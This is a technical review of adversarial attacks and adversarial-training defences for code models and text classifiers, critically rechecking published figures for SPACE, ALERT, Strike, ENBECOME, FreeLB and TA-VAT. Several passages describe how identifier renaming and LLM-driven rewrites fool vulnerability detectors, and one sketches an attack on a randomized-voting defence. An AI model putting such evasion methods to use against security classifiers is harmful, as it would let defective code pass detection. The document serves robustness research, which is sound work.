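The top row of the table probably comes from a different model, GraphCodeBERT. Yang and colleagues had already published success rates of 55.17%, 71.98% and 76.95% for that model on this task. Two of these are identical to the figures Li and colleagues give for ordinary training, and the third differs only by swapped digits, so Li and colleagues most likely copied the row. If so, the "MHM" figure comes from Yang and colleagues' variant of MHM, which draws its new names from ALERT's pool of natural ones. The claim that SPACE reduces attack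 success by more than ten points depends on this row, but the comparison between all-token training and SPACE does not.

Li and colleagues report these attacks only for GraphCodeBERT. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on vulnerability detection, ALERT succeeded 76.95% of the time against GraphCodeBERT and 53.62% against CodeBERT. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) suggests that renaming affects GraphCodeBERT more because it receives variable names explicitly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in clone detection, where the model decides whether two programs do the same thing, ALERT succeeded 7.96% of the time against GraphCodeBERT and 27.79% against CodeBERT. SPACE might protect CodeBERT less in defect detection, since renaming is a smaller problem for it there.

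### Training against the test

MHM and ALERT change only identifiers, and they change every occurrence of a name in the same way. SPACE does the same to embeddings during training. SPACE and ALERT also use similar calculations in their searches: SPACE adds up gradients over all occurrences of a name, and ALERT adds up losses of confidence. The attack results therefore show how well SPACE defends against the kind of change it trains on, but not that it makes a model more robust in general.

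A Python code search test that replaces all function arguments with names such as `arg_0` and `arg_1` supports this reading. CodeBERT scored 27.2 after ordinary training, 28.3 after all-token training and 32.6 after SPACE, and GraphCodeBERT scored 35.2, 37.8 and 41.3. SPACE led all-token training by 4.3 and 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 and 1.1 on ordinary Python code. The two tests calculate their scores differently, so these leads are only roughly comparable, but SPACE seems to help most when names change.

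Li and colleagues also built altered test sets for search and question answering, using three kinds of transformation, including renaming, that should preserve a program's behaviour. The results combine all the transformations, so they cannot show whether SPACE helps against those other than renaming.

| Training | CodeBERT search score on altered code | Loss from the changes | GraphCodeBERT search score on altered code | Loss from the changes |
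|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 5.5 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| Every token | 64.7 | 4.8 | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| Names only | 68.3 | 1.9 | 70.3 | 2.1 |

SPACE clearly did best, but Li and colleagues understate how much all-token training helped. They write that it typically reduced the damage by less than 0.5 points. In their own figures, it reduced the damage by an average of 0.7 points for CodeBERT and 2.2 for GraphCodeBERT, and by more than 0.5 points in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language.

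Attackers can change more than names. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Strike, an attack that uses a large language model to rewrite the code before renaming anything. The language model inserts lines that do nothing, rewrites loops and conditions in other forms, and reorders independent statements. On vulnerability detection, Strike fooled three code models in 98.5% of the cases they had classified correctly. ALERT's success rate on the same models ranged from 50% to 76%.

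Duan and colleagues did not test SPACE, so it is unknown how well a names-only defence would perform. Strike's figures should also be read with some caution. Duan and colleagues do not claim that every rewritten program is formally equivalent to the original, so some successes may involve code whose right answer has changed. They call their dataset Juliet, but its split sizes and CodeBERT's 63.76% accuracy are identical to those Yang and colleagues report for Devign.

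### A larger budget for names

SPACE applies the limit ε to each name's perturbation separately rather than to the total, which grows when a perturbation is copied to several places.

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, including four variable names that each occur three times and are each one token long. Each name's perturbation can reach size ε, and the four names fill 12 positions. The whole perturbation can then reach

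√(12 × ε²) = √12 ε ≈ 3.46ε

More generally, the limit is ε times the square root of the total number of name occurrences. The array loop has two occurrences of `filename` and four of `i`, so its limit is √6 ε, or about 2.45ε.

The difference is even greater for individual tokens. If all 100 tokens have equally large gradients, an all-token search moves each one by only a tenth of ε. The table compares this with SPACE at its limit and with a names-only search under a single shared budget. Li and colleagues did not try that names-only search.

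| | Every token, shared budget | Names only, separate budgets (SPACE) | Names only, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole perturbation | ε | 3.46ε | ε |
| Shift of each name token | 0.10ε | ε | 0.29ε |
| Shift of each other token | 0.10ε | 0 | 0 |

SPACE can therefore move each name token ten times as far as the all-token search can. The ALERT and MHM attacks change names, so a model trained with larger changes to names should resist them better, even if perturbing keywords does no harm.

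The step size creates the same imbalance. SPACE moves every name by the full distance η at each step, whereas an all-token search divides one step of length η among all the tokens. For defect detection, η was 0.0005. The perturbations start at zero and are updated only twice before the last of the three runs, so each name's perturbation is at most 0.001 when the model trains on it. If ε was larger than that, the projection had no effect, and the step size alone limited how large SPACE's perturbations could get.

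Li and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the validation set. Their appendix lists the number of steps and the step size for each task, but not ε or whether they tuned the all-token version separately. If they did, all-token training may already have had its best budget. If they reused SPACE's settings, all-token training had a much smaller total perturbation and the comparison was unfair to it. A fairer test would try a range of budgets for both methods and compare the best result of each.

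### Whether altered keywords caused the difference

Li and colleagues attribute SPACE's advantage partly to the label flips it avoids, but they did not measure any flips, and nobody checked whether perturbing a keyword had changed a program's meaning. All-token training mostly improved the results, which would be surprising if it had mislabelled a large share of the examples. It could still have done some harm that its benefits outweighed.

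The small step size makes frequent label flips unlikely. If the all-token version used the same settings, it moved no token by more than 0.001, which could turn `<` into `<=` only if their embeddings were less than 0.002 apart. Li and colleagues do not report these distances, but a model could hardly distinguish two symbols whose embeddings were that close.

Judging by the results with random noise, most of SPACE's advantage under attack probably comes from larger changes to names, or from leaving other tokens undisturbed for reasons unrelated to labels. Random noise is not aimed at harmful directions, so it should change a keyword's meaning even less often than an optimised perturbation does. Yet restricting it to names still lowered ALERT's success rate by 5.2 points, about two thirds of the 7.6-point reduction for optimised perturbations.

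The better accuracy on unaltered code needs a different explanation, because those tests involved no renaming. Code models may rely too heavily on names. ALERT could reverse about three quarters of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers in defect detection just by renaming local variables, which doesn't change what a program does. Training that makes names less reliable could lead a model to use the rest of the code more, which would also help on unaltered code. This would favour perturbing names even if perturbing keywords were harmless.

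Li and colleagues also did not test SPACE's two constraints separately. SPACE leaves keywords unperturbed and gives every occurrence of a name the same perturbation. A version that perturbed only names, but perturbed each occurrence independently, would show how much the shared perturbation contributes.

Perturbing only keywords and operators would test the label-flip argument more directly. If such perturbations often changed the right answer, training on them should reduce accuracy. Another test could use real edits like those Sellik and colleagues made, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. If all-token training had caused over-invariance, the model would miss more of the resulting defects than a model trained with SPACE. Li and colleagues tested only changes that should not change the answer, so their robustness results could not reveal over-invariance in either method.

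Whether a new name is harmless also depends on the task. Renaming a function's local variables doesn't change whether it is vulnerable, but the answer to a question about the code may contain a variable's name. When Li and colleagues renamed identifiers in the question-answering test set, they made the same changes in the questions and answers to keep them correct. During training, SPACE perturbs the names in the code, but the reference answer keeps the original names. A perturbation large enough to turn one name into another would make the reference answer wrong, even though the program would still do the same thing.

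### Later work on identifier embeddings

No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison between SPACE and all-token training. Later work has perturbed identifier embeddings for other purposes. In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to predicting a vulnerability's type and finding the lines that contain it. They used Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions that covers 91 types of vulnerability, many of them rare. They hoped that perturbed examples would make up for the shortage of real ones.

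Chen and colleagues start with random noise on each identifier and add more to identifiers that receive more of the model's attention. They then use a gradient search to increase the loss while keeping the perturbation within a limit ε. They also use the program's syntax tree and dependency graph to discard perturbations that would alter how the code works. It is unclear how this check applies to embeddings, since a slightly shifted vector does not correspond to a new program whose graph could differ.

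They compared each model with and without the perturbations. The table gives the F1 score for predicting the vulnerability type and the share of cases in which a vulnerable line was among the model's top ten predictions. CodeT5 is a pretrained code model that can also generate text.

| Model | Type prediction, without | Type prediction, with | Top ten lines, without | Top ten lines, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
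| CodeBERT | 59.65 | 72.81 | 62.13% | 73.28% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.58 | 73.94 | 65.22% | 77.42% |
| CodeT5 | 64.27 | 74.76 | 69.35% | 81.09% |

These gains of 10 to 13 points are much larger than SPACE's, but the tasks and data differ. Chen and colleagues did not test a version that perturbs every token, so their results cannot show whether perturbing only names was better. They describe the method as improving robustness but did not attack the trained models.

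Chen and colleagues' results show how much the budget can matter. With CodeT5, the F1 score for type prediction was 73.42 at an ε of 0.01, 74.76 at 0.02 and 71.14 at 0.05. They attribute the drop at 0.05 to excessive semantic noise, even though they perturbed only names. They give 0.02 as their final setting but describe the experiments in the table as using 0.03. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.05, a factor of 2.5, lowered the score by 3.6 points. The budgets of SPACE and all-token training can differ by a similar factor or more, and the two methods differed by less than two points in defect detection.

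## Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Rewriting source code produces real code that attackers can submit and that people can compile and run to check whether its label still holds. Nobody can check a shifted embedding this way, because it is not a program.

### Why behaviour stays the same

Renaming a variable is safe because a compiler uses the name only to connect each use of the variable with its declaration. If the new name replaces the old one everywhere and does not already appear in the code, each use still refers to the same declaration.

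Dead code is code that never runs, so a block that starts with `if (false)` can contain any valid statements. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which produces variants of security puzzles to test language models, inserts loops that never run. These loops can reuse the program's variable names, which may confuse a model but cannot affect the result. Other rewrites replace an expression with an equivalent one, such as `x > 0` with `0 < x`.

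Such rules have exceptions. Java's compiler, for instance, rejects any statement directly after a `return`, even a harmless one. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), only 16 of 39 published rewrites were usable, partly because of differences between programming languages and errors in unusual cases.

### When the label depends on names

Question answering is not the only task in which the right answer can depend on names. Consider this Java method:

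```java
int getBalance() {
    return this.balance;
}
```

Renaming the field `balance` to `age` throughout the class does not change what the program does. But in code search, the method matches the query "get the account balance" only because of its names. If the task is to predict the method's name from its body, the best answer is now `getAge`, but the label is still `getBalance`. Searching for names that raise the loss makes such errors more likely, because names that point to a different answer tend to raise it.

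### Program sketches

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, trained models to predict method names while an adversary rewrote the methods. The adversary may apply k rewrites in a row, so the training objective becomes

min over θ of E [ max over q in Qₖ of L(θ, q(x), y) ]

Here x is the original program, q is a sequence of k rewrites together with any new names they need, and Qₖ is the set of all such sequences. This set replaces the ball of radius ε. Renaming the counter in the array loop now counts as one change, although it alters four tokens. Replacing `<` with `<=` introduces a defect and is not allowed, so the budget no longer favours it.

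The set is far too large to search completely. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, a method with three arguments has about 3.4 trillion possible combinations of argument names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore separate the choice of rewrite from the choice of names.

1. Before training, they parse each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together. They apply each rewrite to the tree but leave a gap wherever it needs a new name or piece of text. The result is called a program sketch.
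2. During training, they put a placeholder in the gap and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. The gradient has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, which estimates how much that word would raise the loss. If the same gap occurs in several places, they average the gradients.
3. They fill the gap with the word that has the highest entry. Different gaps must receive different words, so two variables cannot end up with the same name.
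4. They compare the losses on the completed sketches and train on the worst rewrite along with the original code.

Preparing the sketches in advance keeps the slow work on syntax trees out of the training loop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also save time by training with one rewrite per program, choosing new names once every one or two passes through the data, and picking one rewrite for a whole batch. The search therefore only approximates the worst case. Clean code makes up 40% of the weight in the training loss.

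Three of the eight rewrites rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The other five add dead code, add a print statement, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, unroll one step of a loop, or wrap the method in an error handler that passes on any error. Two of the eight can change the program's behaviour. A print statement adds output, and renaming a field is safe only if the rest of the class changes too, because the field is declared outside the method.

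### What the search added

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two models on four collections of Java and Python methods. One is a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of word parts. The other is code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over the four collections. The attacks use gradient search to fill gaps, as in training.

| Training | Recurrent, unaltered | One rewrite | Five rewrites | code2seq, unaltered | One rewrite | Five rewrites |
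|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Random rewrite added | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
| Worst rewrite, random names | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Worst rewrite, optimised names | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Searching for harmful rewrites helped both models. Under the one-rewrite attack, choosing the worst rewrite instead of a random one added 6.7 points for the recurrent network, and optimising the names added another 3.3. For code2seq, the gains were 3.1 and 2.9. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq benefits less because one rewrite can alter many of the paths it reads.

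Training with one rewrite also protected the models against an attack that applied five. However, the attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences for each program. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried 50 on one of their trained models, its score fell from 29.7 to 27.4, so the table somewhat overstates robustness to this attack.

Training on rewritten programs improved accuracy on unaltered code here, by 5.8 points for the recurrent network. The gain was just as large with random names, so it did not depend on finding the most harmful names. However, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, warns that such training can make a model worse on ordinary code.

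The attacks use the same eight rewrites as training, so the results don't show whether the models would resist unfamiliar ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also did not test embedding perturbations, so there is no direct comparison with vanilla adversarial training.

### Deleting and reordering parts of the tree

Using a syntax tree to make a change does not guarantee that the change is harmless. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, altered programs in four ways and kept the original label each time:

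- The signature attack replaces the function's name with a random word.
- The subtree attack deletes a randomly chosen part of the syntax tree.
- Two reconstruction attacks list the program's tokens in the order in which a computer visits them in the tree. A depth-first visit finishes one branch before starting the next, while a breadth-first visit goes through the tree level by level.

None of these methods searches for the change that most increases the loss. Their "adversarial training" adds the loss on altered programs to the loss on the originals, so it is closer to data augmentation.

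Deleting code can easily change the right answer. If the deleted part checks that an index is within an array's bounds, a safe function may become defective. In translation between programming languages, the reference answer still includes the deleted code, so the model would have to guess it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues describe the reordered programs as containing equivalent information, although they concede that the new order may not fully retain the meaning. For breadth-first order, the loss is easy to demonstrate. These two pieces of C code behave differently:

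```c
if (a) { f(); g(); }
if (b) { h(); }
```

```c
if (a) { f(); }
if (b) { g(); h(); }
```

A breadth-first visit lists both conditions and both pairs of braces before it reaches the function calls. The calls then appear in the order `f`, `g`, `h` for both programs, and nothing shows which braces contained `g`. The visit turns both programs into the same sequence of tokens, so no model could always tell them apart.

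An ordinary left-to-right depth-first traversal would reproduce the original code. The version that Chen, Sun and colleagues illustrate visits the last branch first and lists the tokens in exactly reverse order. Someone who knew this could recover the program, but the reversed text would not compile, so it is an unfamiliar encoding of the program rather than an equivalent program.

The table shows CodeT5's results on altered test programs before and after training on the same kind of alteration. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a model's output shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

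| Alteration | Defect accuracy, before → after | Translation BLEU, before → after | Summary BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.78% | 81.95 | 19.55 |
| Function name replaced | 64.34% → 63.55% | 78.08 → 82.12 | 14.84 → 18.00 |
| Subtree deleted | 62.77% → 63.07% | 47.69 → 66.07 | 18.69 → 18.66 |
| Breadth-first order | 57.39% → 60.51% | 11.94 → 34.94 | 10.19 → 15.68 |
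| Depth-first order | 56.88% → 54.80% | 8.70 → 46.94 | 8.90 → 17.88 |

Training recovered much of the loss in translation. It did the same in writing summaries, except when subtrees had been deleted. The defect detection figures contradict Chen, Sun and colleagues' claim that the improvement was consistent across models and tasks. On depth-first code, all four models they tested detected defects less accurately after the training. In clone detection on the same kind of input, the F1 score of another model, UniXcoder, fell from 82.10 to 65.28.

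The results for replaced function names are also hard to interpret. GraphCodeBERT scored 18.72 on Java summaries with and without the attack, but lost between 2 and 11 points in each of the other five languages. The attack may have left most of the Java code unchanged.

Training on deleted or reordered code can teach a model to guess what is missing or to read a scrambled format. These skills may be useful, but they differ from ignoring a harmless rewrite. In defect detection, such training could also encourage over-invariance, where the model ignores changes that matter.

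### Random names and a majority vote

Harmless rewrites can also protect a model after training. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ENBECOME, which makes 100 copies of each program it receives. In each copy, it randomly selects 90% of the identifiers and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, making the same change wherever a name occurs. The model classifies all 100 copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer.

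The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which averages an image classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) had already adapted it to code, using random renaming to estimate whether a model's prediction was wrong.

Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with SPACE, which perturbs identifier embeddings, and with RoPGen, which trains on automatic changes to coding style. They used CodeBERT for defect detection and attacked it with MHM, ALERT and CODA, which targets program structure.

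| Defence | Clean accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success | CODA success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 36.12% | 46.80% | 44.39% | 42.43% |
| SPACE | 64.23% | 23.40% | 29.85% | 28.64% | 27.29% |
| RoPGen | 63.40% | 20.50% | 21.47% | 23.34% | 21.77% |
| ENBECOME | 62.15% | 8.80% | 8.74% | 11.70% | 9.74% |

SPACE did better in Han and colleagues' experiments than in its original robustness tests. It lowered ALERT's success rate by 17 points, compared with 11 points for GraphCodeBERT in Li and colleagues' experiments, and helped against an attack that targets structure. Han and colleagues did not include all-token training, so their results do not show how much of this benefit came from perturbing only names.

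ENBECOME had by far the lowest attack success rates. Its abstract reports a 0.29% loss of accuracy, but the detailed results show a gain of 0.29 points. Other models lost accuracy, such as GraphCodeBERT, which lost 1.2 points, and CodeLlama, a larger language model for code, which lost 2.4. The vote is also slow, taking about 0.72 seconds per function compared with 0.015 for SPACE.

The attack results may overstate the protection. Adversarial names often work only in a precise form, so random edits can easily spoil them. Han and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to defeat the vote. An attacker who tested each candidate name on many randomly edited copies might find names that still fool the model after editing. This attack would take far more computation but would test the defence better.

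### The certified radius

Han and colleagues also report a certified radius, the number of identifiers that an attacker could change without affecting the majority answer. In defect detection, the average radius was 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers per function.

Suppose a function has ten identifiers and each copy hides nine of them behind a fixed placeholder. If an attacker changes r names, the one visible name is among them with probability r/10. In all other copies the changes are hidden, so the model receives the same input as before the attack. The probability of the right answer can therefore fall by at most r/10.

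If all 100 copies receive the right answer, the true probability of a right answer is at least 93%, according to the method's statistical test. Changing four names could lower this bound to 53%, which is still a majority, so the answer cannot change. Changing five could lower it to 43%, so the certified radius is four.

This argument requires replacing names with a placeholder, but ENBECOME edits their characters instead. In an example from Han and colleagues, an attacker renames `nbits` to `mp3`. A placeholder would hide the difference, but random edits might turn `nbits` into `nbQts` and `mp3` into `mQ3`. The model then receives different inputs, and the proof no longer applies. As described, ENBECOME therefore does not guarantee the reported radius, although a version with placeholders could.

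Renaming a program's own variables does not make its defect label wrong, so a valid guarantee would be more useful here than for the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

### Fine-tuning on altered instructions

When a model writes programs from instructions, the instructions can change as well as the code. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of between one and seven billion parameters on instructions with typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense and other alterations.

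The table gives average results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The success rate is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes the tests, and the relative loss is the fraction by which this rate falls when the instructions change.

| Fine-tuning | Original instructions | Altered instructions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Original data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
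| Altered data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Almost all the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Ordinary data raised the success rate on altered instructions by 20.1 points. Altered data added only another 0.5 and lowered the success rate on the original instructions by one point. The relative loss overstates the benefit of altered data because it also falls when a model does worse on the original instructions. Two of the six model versions did slightly worse on altered instructions after training on altered data than after ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training examples contained alterations.

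Changes to instructions are less constrained than program rewrites, because no compiler can check whether an instruction has kept its meaning. One training example asks for a function that flips the characters at odd positions in a text. If a synonym tool replaced "odd" with "strange", the reference program would no longer match the instruction.

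## Sentence classification: where perturbing every token helps

Vanilla adversarial training, which perturbs every token, has made classifiers of reviews, news articles and sentence pairs more accurate in most published tests. It has even helped classifiers judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Methods that limit the direction of the perturbation have reached about the same accuracy. Classifiers trained by perturbing every token with a looser limit on the perturbation have usually resisted attacks better than those trained on synonyms.

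### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

Miyato and colleagues tested all-token perturbations on five text datasets. They pretrained a recurrent network as a language model, then trained it to classify texts with perturbations found by a one-step search. They also tested virtual adversarial training, their variant for unlabelled text. The table shows error rates on unaltered test data.

| Training | IMDb film reviews | Elec product reviews | RCV1 news topics | Rotten Tomatoes film snippets | DBpedia categories |
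|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 17.9% | 0.90% |
| Random noise | 7.20% | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.85% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 16.8% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 19.1% | 0.76% |

On IMDb, models given adversarial training classified about 295 more of the 25,000 test reviews correctly than models given ordinary training, while random noise gained only about 50. Virtual adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on Rotten Tomatoes, whose snippets average 20 words. Miyato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets for that task but nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. They suspect that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text, so the model learned to resist perturbations at the expense of classifying correctly.

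They also examined the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. The cosine distance between the two words, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, grew from 0.36 to 0.46. Random noise barely changed this distance.

Probably the best argument for perturbing every token is that the model learns its word embeddings, so training can change the distances between them. The distance between two images is fixed, so a budget that reaches an image with a different label will always reach it. With words, if the ball around "good" extends into a region where the model predicts "negative", the loss there is high, and training can lower it by moving "good" and "bad" apart. Changing the label then takes a larger perturbation, while the budget stays the same. However,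 the model can separate two words in this way only if they lead to different labels in the training data, and rare words may not occur often enough for it to learn the difference.

### FreeLB: using the gradient from every step

The forward and backward pass in each step of a PGD search can also give the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training discards that gradient and updates the model only on the final perturbation. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the gradients from all K steps and updates the parameters θ once, using their average:

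(1/K) [ ∇L(θ, X + δ₀, y) + … + ∇L(θ, X + δ_{K−1}, y) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and δ₀ is a small random perturbation. The effect is similar to training on a batch K times as large, containing each sentence at several distances from the original. If the search eventually changes a sentence's meaning, the label may still be correct for the earlier, smaller perturbations.

Many language models use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. FreeLB keeps the same parts off for all K steps of its search, so that every step raises the loss of the same network.

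In 2019, Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. It raised the overall test score of BERT-base, a pretrained language model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a group of larger RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8, then the best result on the benchmark. FreeLB also improved RoBERTa's test accuracy on school science questions by 0.7 points on an easy set and 0.9 on a hard one.

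The gains were larger on two of the smaller GLUE tasks: CoLA, in which the model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and RTE, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the median of five runs with RoBERTa-large on the development sets, which researchers use to compare methods before the final test.

| Training | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.57 | 85.61 |
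| FreeLB, new dropout at each step | 69.31 | 87.14 |
| FreeLB, same dropout at each step | 71.12 | 88.13 |

### TA-VAT: more room for influential tokens

Li and Qiu built TA-VAT (Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training) on FreeLB. They objected that FreeLB starts every search from random noise, even though a word such as "not" may have a similar effect in many sentences. They also wanted a separate limit for each token.

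TA-VAT stores one perturbation for every item in the model's vocabulary and uses it as follows:

1. For each token in a sentence, look up the stored perturbation and start the search there.
2. Move each token's perturbation by one step of length α in the direction of that token's gradient.
3. Multiply the result by the size that the token's perturbation had before the step, divided by the largest such size in the sentence.
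4. Shrink the whole set of perturbations if its total size exceeds ε.
5. After K steps, store each token's new perturbation for the next sentence that contains it.

Suppose two tokens start with perturbations of size 0.04 and 0.02, the step size is 0.03, and both gradients point the same way as the stored perturbations. The step increases the sizes to 0.07 and 0.05. The scaling factors are 1 and 0.5, so the final sizes are 0.07 and 0.025. The first perturbation was twice as large as the second and is now 2.8 times as large.

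Li and Qiu describe this rule as allowing larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients. But the algorithm as written divides each token's gradient by its own size, so that size does not affect the step. A token is allowed a larger perturbation when its gradient keeps pointing in the same direction, because its stored perturbation then keeps growing.

In either case, the tokens that most consistently affect the answer can move furthest. SPACE does nearly the opposite for code by perturbing only names and leaving keywords and operators unchanged, however much they affect the answer. The reasoning behind SPACE implies that TA-VAT should produce more wrong labels than FreeLB, because TA-VAT lets the word that decides a sentence's label move furthest.

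The results do not show such harm. The table compares the three kinds of training with BERT-base. Li and Qiu ran all the development-set experiments themselves but took the test scores for ordinary training and FreeLB from earlier papers. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Task | Ordinary, development | FreeLB, development | TA-VAT, development | Ordinary, test | FreeLB, test | TA-VAT, test |
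|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| MRPC | 84.1 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

TA-VAT's lead over FreeLB is smaller on the test sets than on the development sets, falling from 3.1 points to 1.4 on CoLA and from 4.0 to 0.9 on RTE. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so a four-point lead amounts to 11 examples. Li and Qiu's abstract reports an overall GLUE score of 80.9, compared with 78.3 for ordinary training, but their own test results do not support a gain that large. Across the eight tasks they list, test scores average 80.0 for ordinary training, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TA-VAT.

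The perturbation budgets also differed. TA-VAT adds a token-level perturbation to a FreeLB-style one, and each has its own limit ε. Li and Qiu used FreeLB's published settings for both methods, so TA-VAT's total perturbation could be up to twice as large as FreeLB's.

Removing the stored perturbations lowered the CoLA score from 62.0 to 60.3. Removing only the token-level limits lowered it to 59.5, and removing both lowered it to 57.5.

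Another experiment suggests that much of the gain has little to do with resisting perturbations. Li and Qiu added the stored perturbations to BERT's original embeddings and then trained the model in the ordinary way. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0, compared with 74.0 for TA-VAT. Even perturbations stored while training on CoLA raised the RTE score to 70.0. This second round of training did not perturb the sentences, so the improvement must have come from the changed starting embeddings. The baseline of 63.5 may also have been unusually low. Zhu and colleagues warn that training on these tasks can be very unstable, and Li and Qiu do not report the spread between runs.

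### Perturbing sentences when the label is grammar

CoLA is a good test of whether perturbing every token breaks grammar. If the search often changed "The cats sleep" to "The cat sleep" but kept the label "acceptable", the model would learn to accept such agreement errors, and its score should fall.

CoLA scores rose with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the three pretrained models that Zhu and colleagues or Li and Qiu tested. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which gives 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers, so a model cannot score well by calling nearly every sentence acceptable.

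Sato and colleagues found a similar gain in grammatical error detection, where a model marks the words that are wrong in sentences by learners of English. They measured performance with the F0.5 score, which penalises false alarms more than missed errors. Adversarial perturbations of every token raised the score from 39.21 to 42.28, while random noise raised it only to 39.90.

The perturbations were probably too small to make sentences ungrammatical. A vector close to the one for "cats" probably still works as "cats" for the model. This would fit the results on code, where perturbing every token also mostly helped. These gains therefore don't mean that a model can safely train on ungrammatical sentences with the wrong labels.

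### Perturbations that point towards real words

Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could interpret. Their method finds the ten nearest neighbours of each word and calculates the direction d_k, of length one, from the word to each neighbour k. The word's perturbation must be a combination of these directions:

r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

The search computes the weights α the same way vanilla training computes δ. It takes the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the weights in the sentence and sets α = εg/‖g‖. A neighbour gets a large weight if moving towards it raises the loss steeply. Weights can be negative, which moves the word away from a neighbour.

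| Training | IMDb | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.05% | 6.24% | 12.01% | 17.36% | 0.94% |
| Any direction | 6.12% | 5.94% | 10.93% | 15.84% | 0.92% |
| Towards or away from neighbours | 6.08% | 5.58% | 10.07% | 14.24% | 0.99% |

The restriction lowered the error rate on four of the five collections, though on IMDb the difference was only ten reviews. On DBpedia it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The RCV1 models were weak overall because Sato and colleagues lacked the computing power for full pretraining. Their best error rate there was 10.07%, compared with the 7.40% that Miyato and colleagues reached with ordinary training. The budgets also differed, at 15 for the restricted method and 5 for the unrestricted one, but the first limits the weights and the second limits the perturbation itself.

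A perturbation that points towards a real word may still make the label wrong. In one positive review, the search pushed "better" towards "worse", and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that this direction might change the label. In a sentence from the error-detection task, a learner had written "practise" where "play" was correct, and the search pushed "practise" towards "play". Moving the vector all the way to "play" would have corrected the mistake, but the label would still have marked the word as wrong.

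The same method also found harmless changes. Replacing "this" with "that" in a negative review made one trained model call it positive.

### Fewer words and one neighbour each

Barham and Feizi worried that perturbing every word increases the chance of reversing a review's label. Their method, sparse projected gradient descent, starts with an ordinary perturbation r for each word. It then finds the neighbour whose direction u is closest to that of r, and keeps only the part of r that points towards this neighbour:

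r̂ = (r · u)u

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and a word has two neighbours, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second direction is closer to r, so r̂, the projection of r onto that direction, is (0, 0.8). Sato and colleagues' method could use both directions and keep the whole of r. Finally, Barham and Feizi set the smallest perturbations to zero, so only about a quarter of the words in a review change.

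On IMDb, the error rate was 7.31% with ordinary training of the pretrained network, 6.42% with both earlier adversarial methods, and 6.46% with the sparse one. Perturbing 75% fewer words made almost no difference to accuracy. If all-token training had been producing many wrong labels, the sparse method should have done better. But this evidence is limited, because the sparse method keeps the largest perturbations, and those fall on the words most likely to decide the label.

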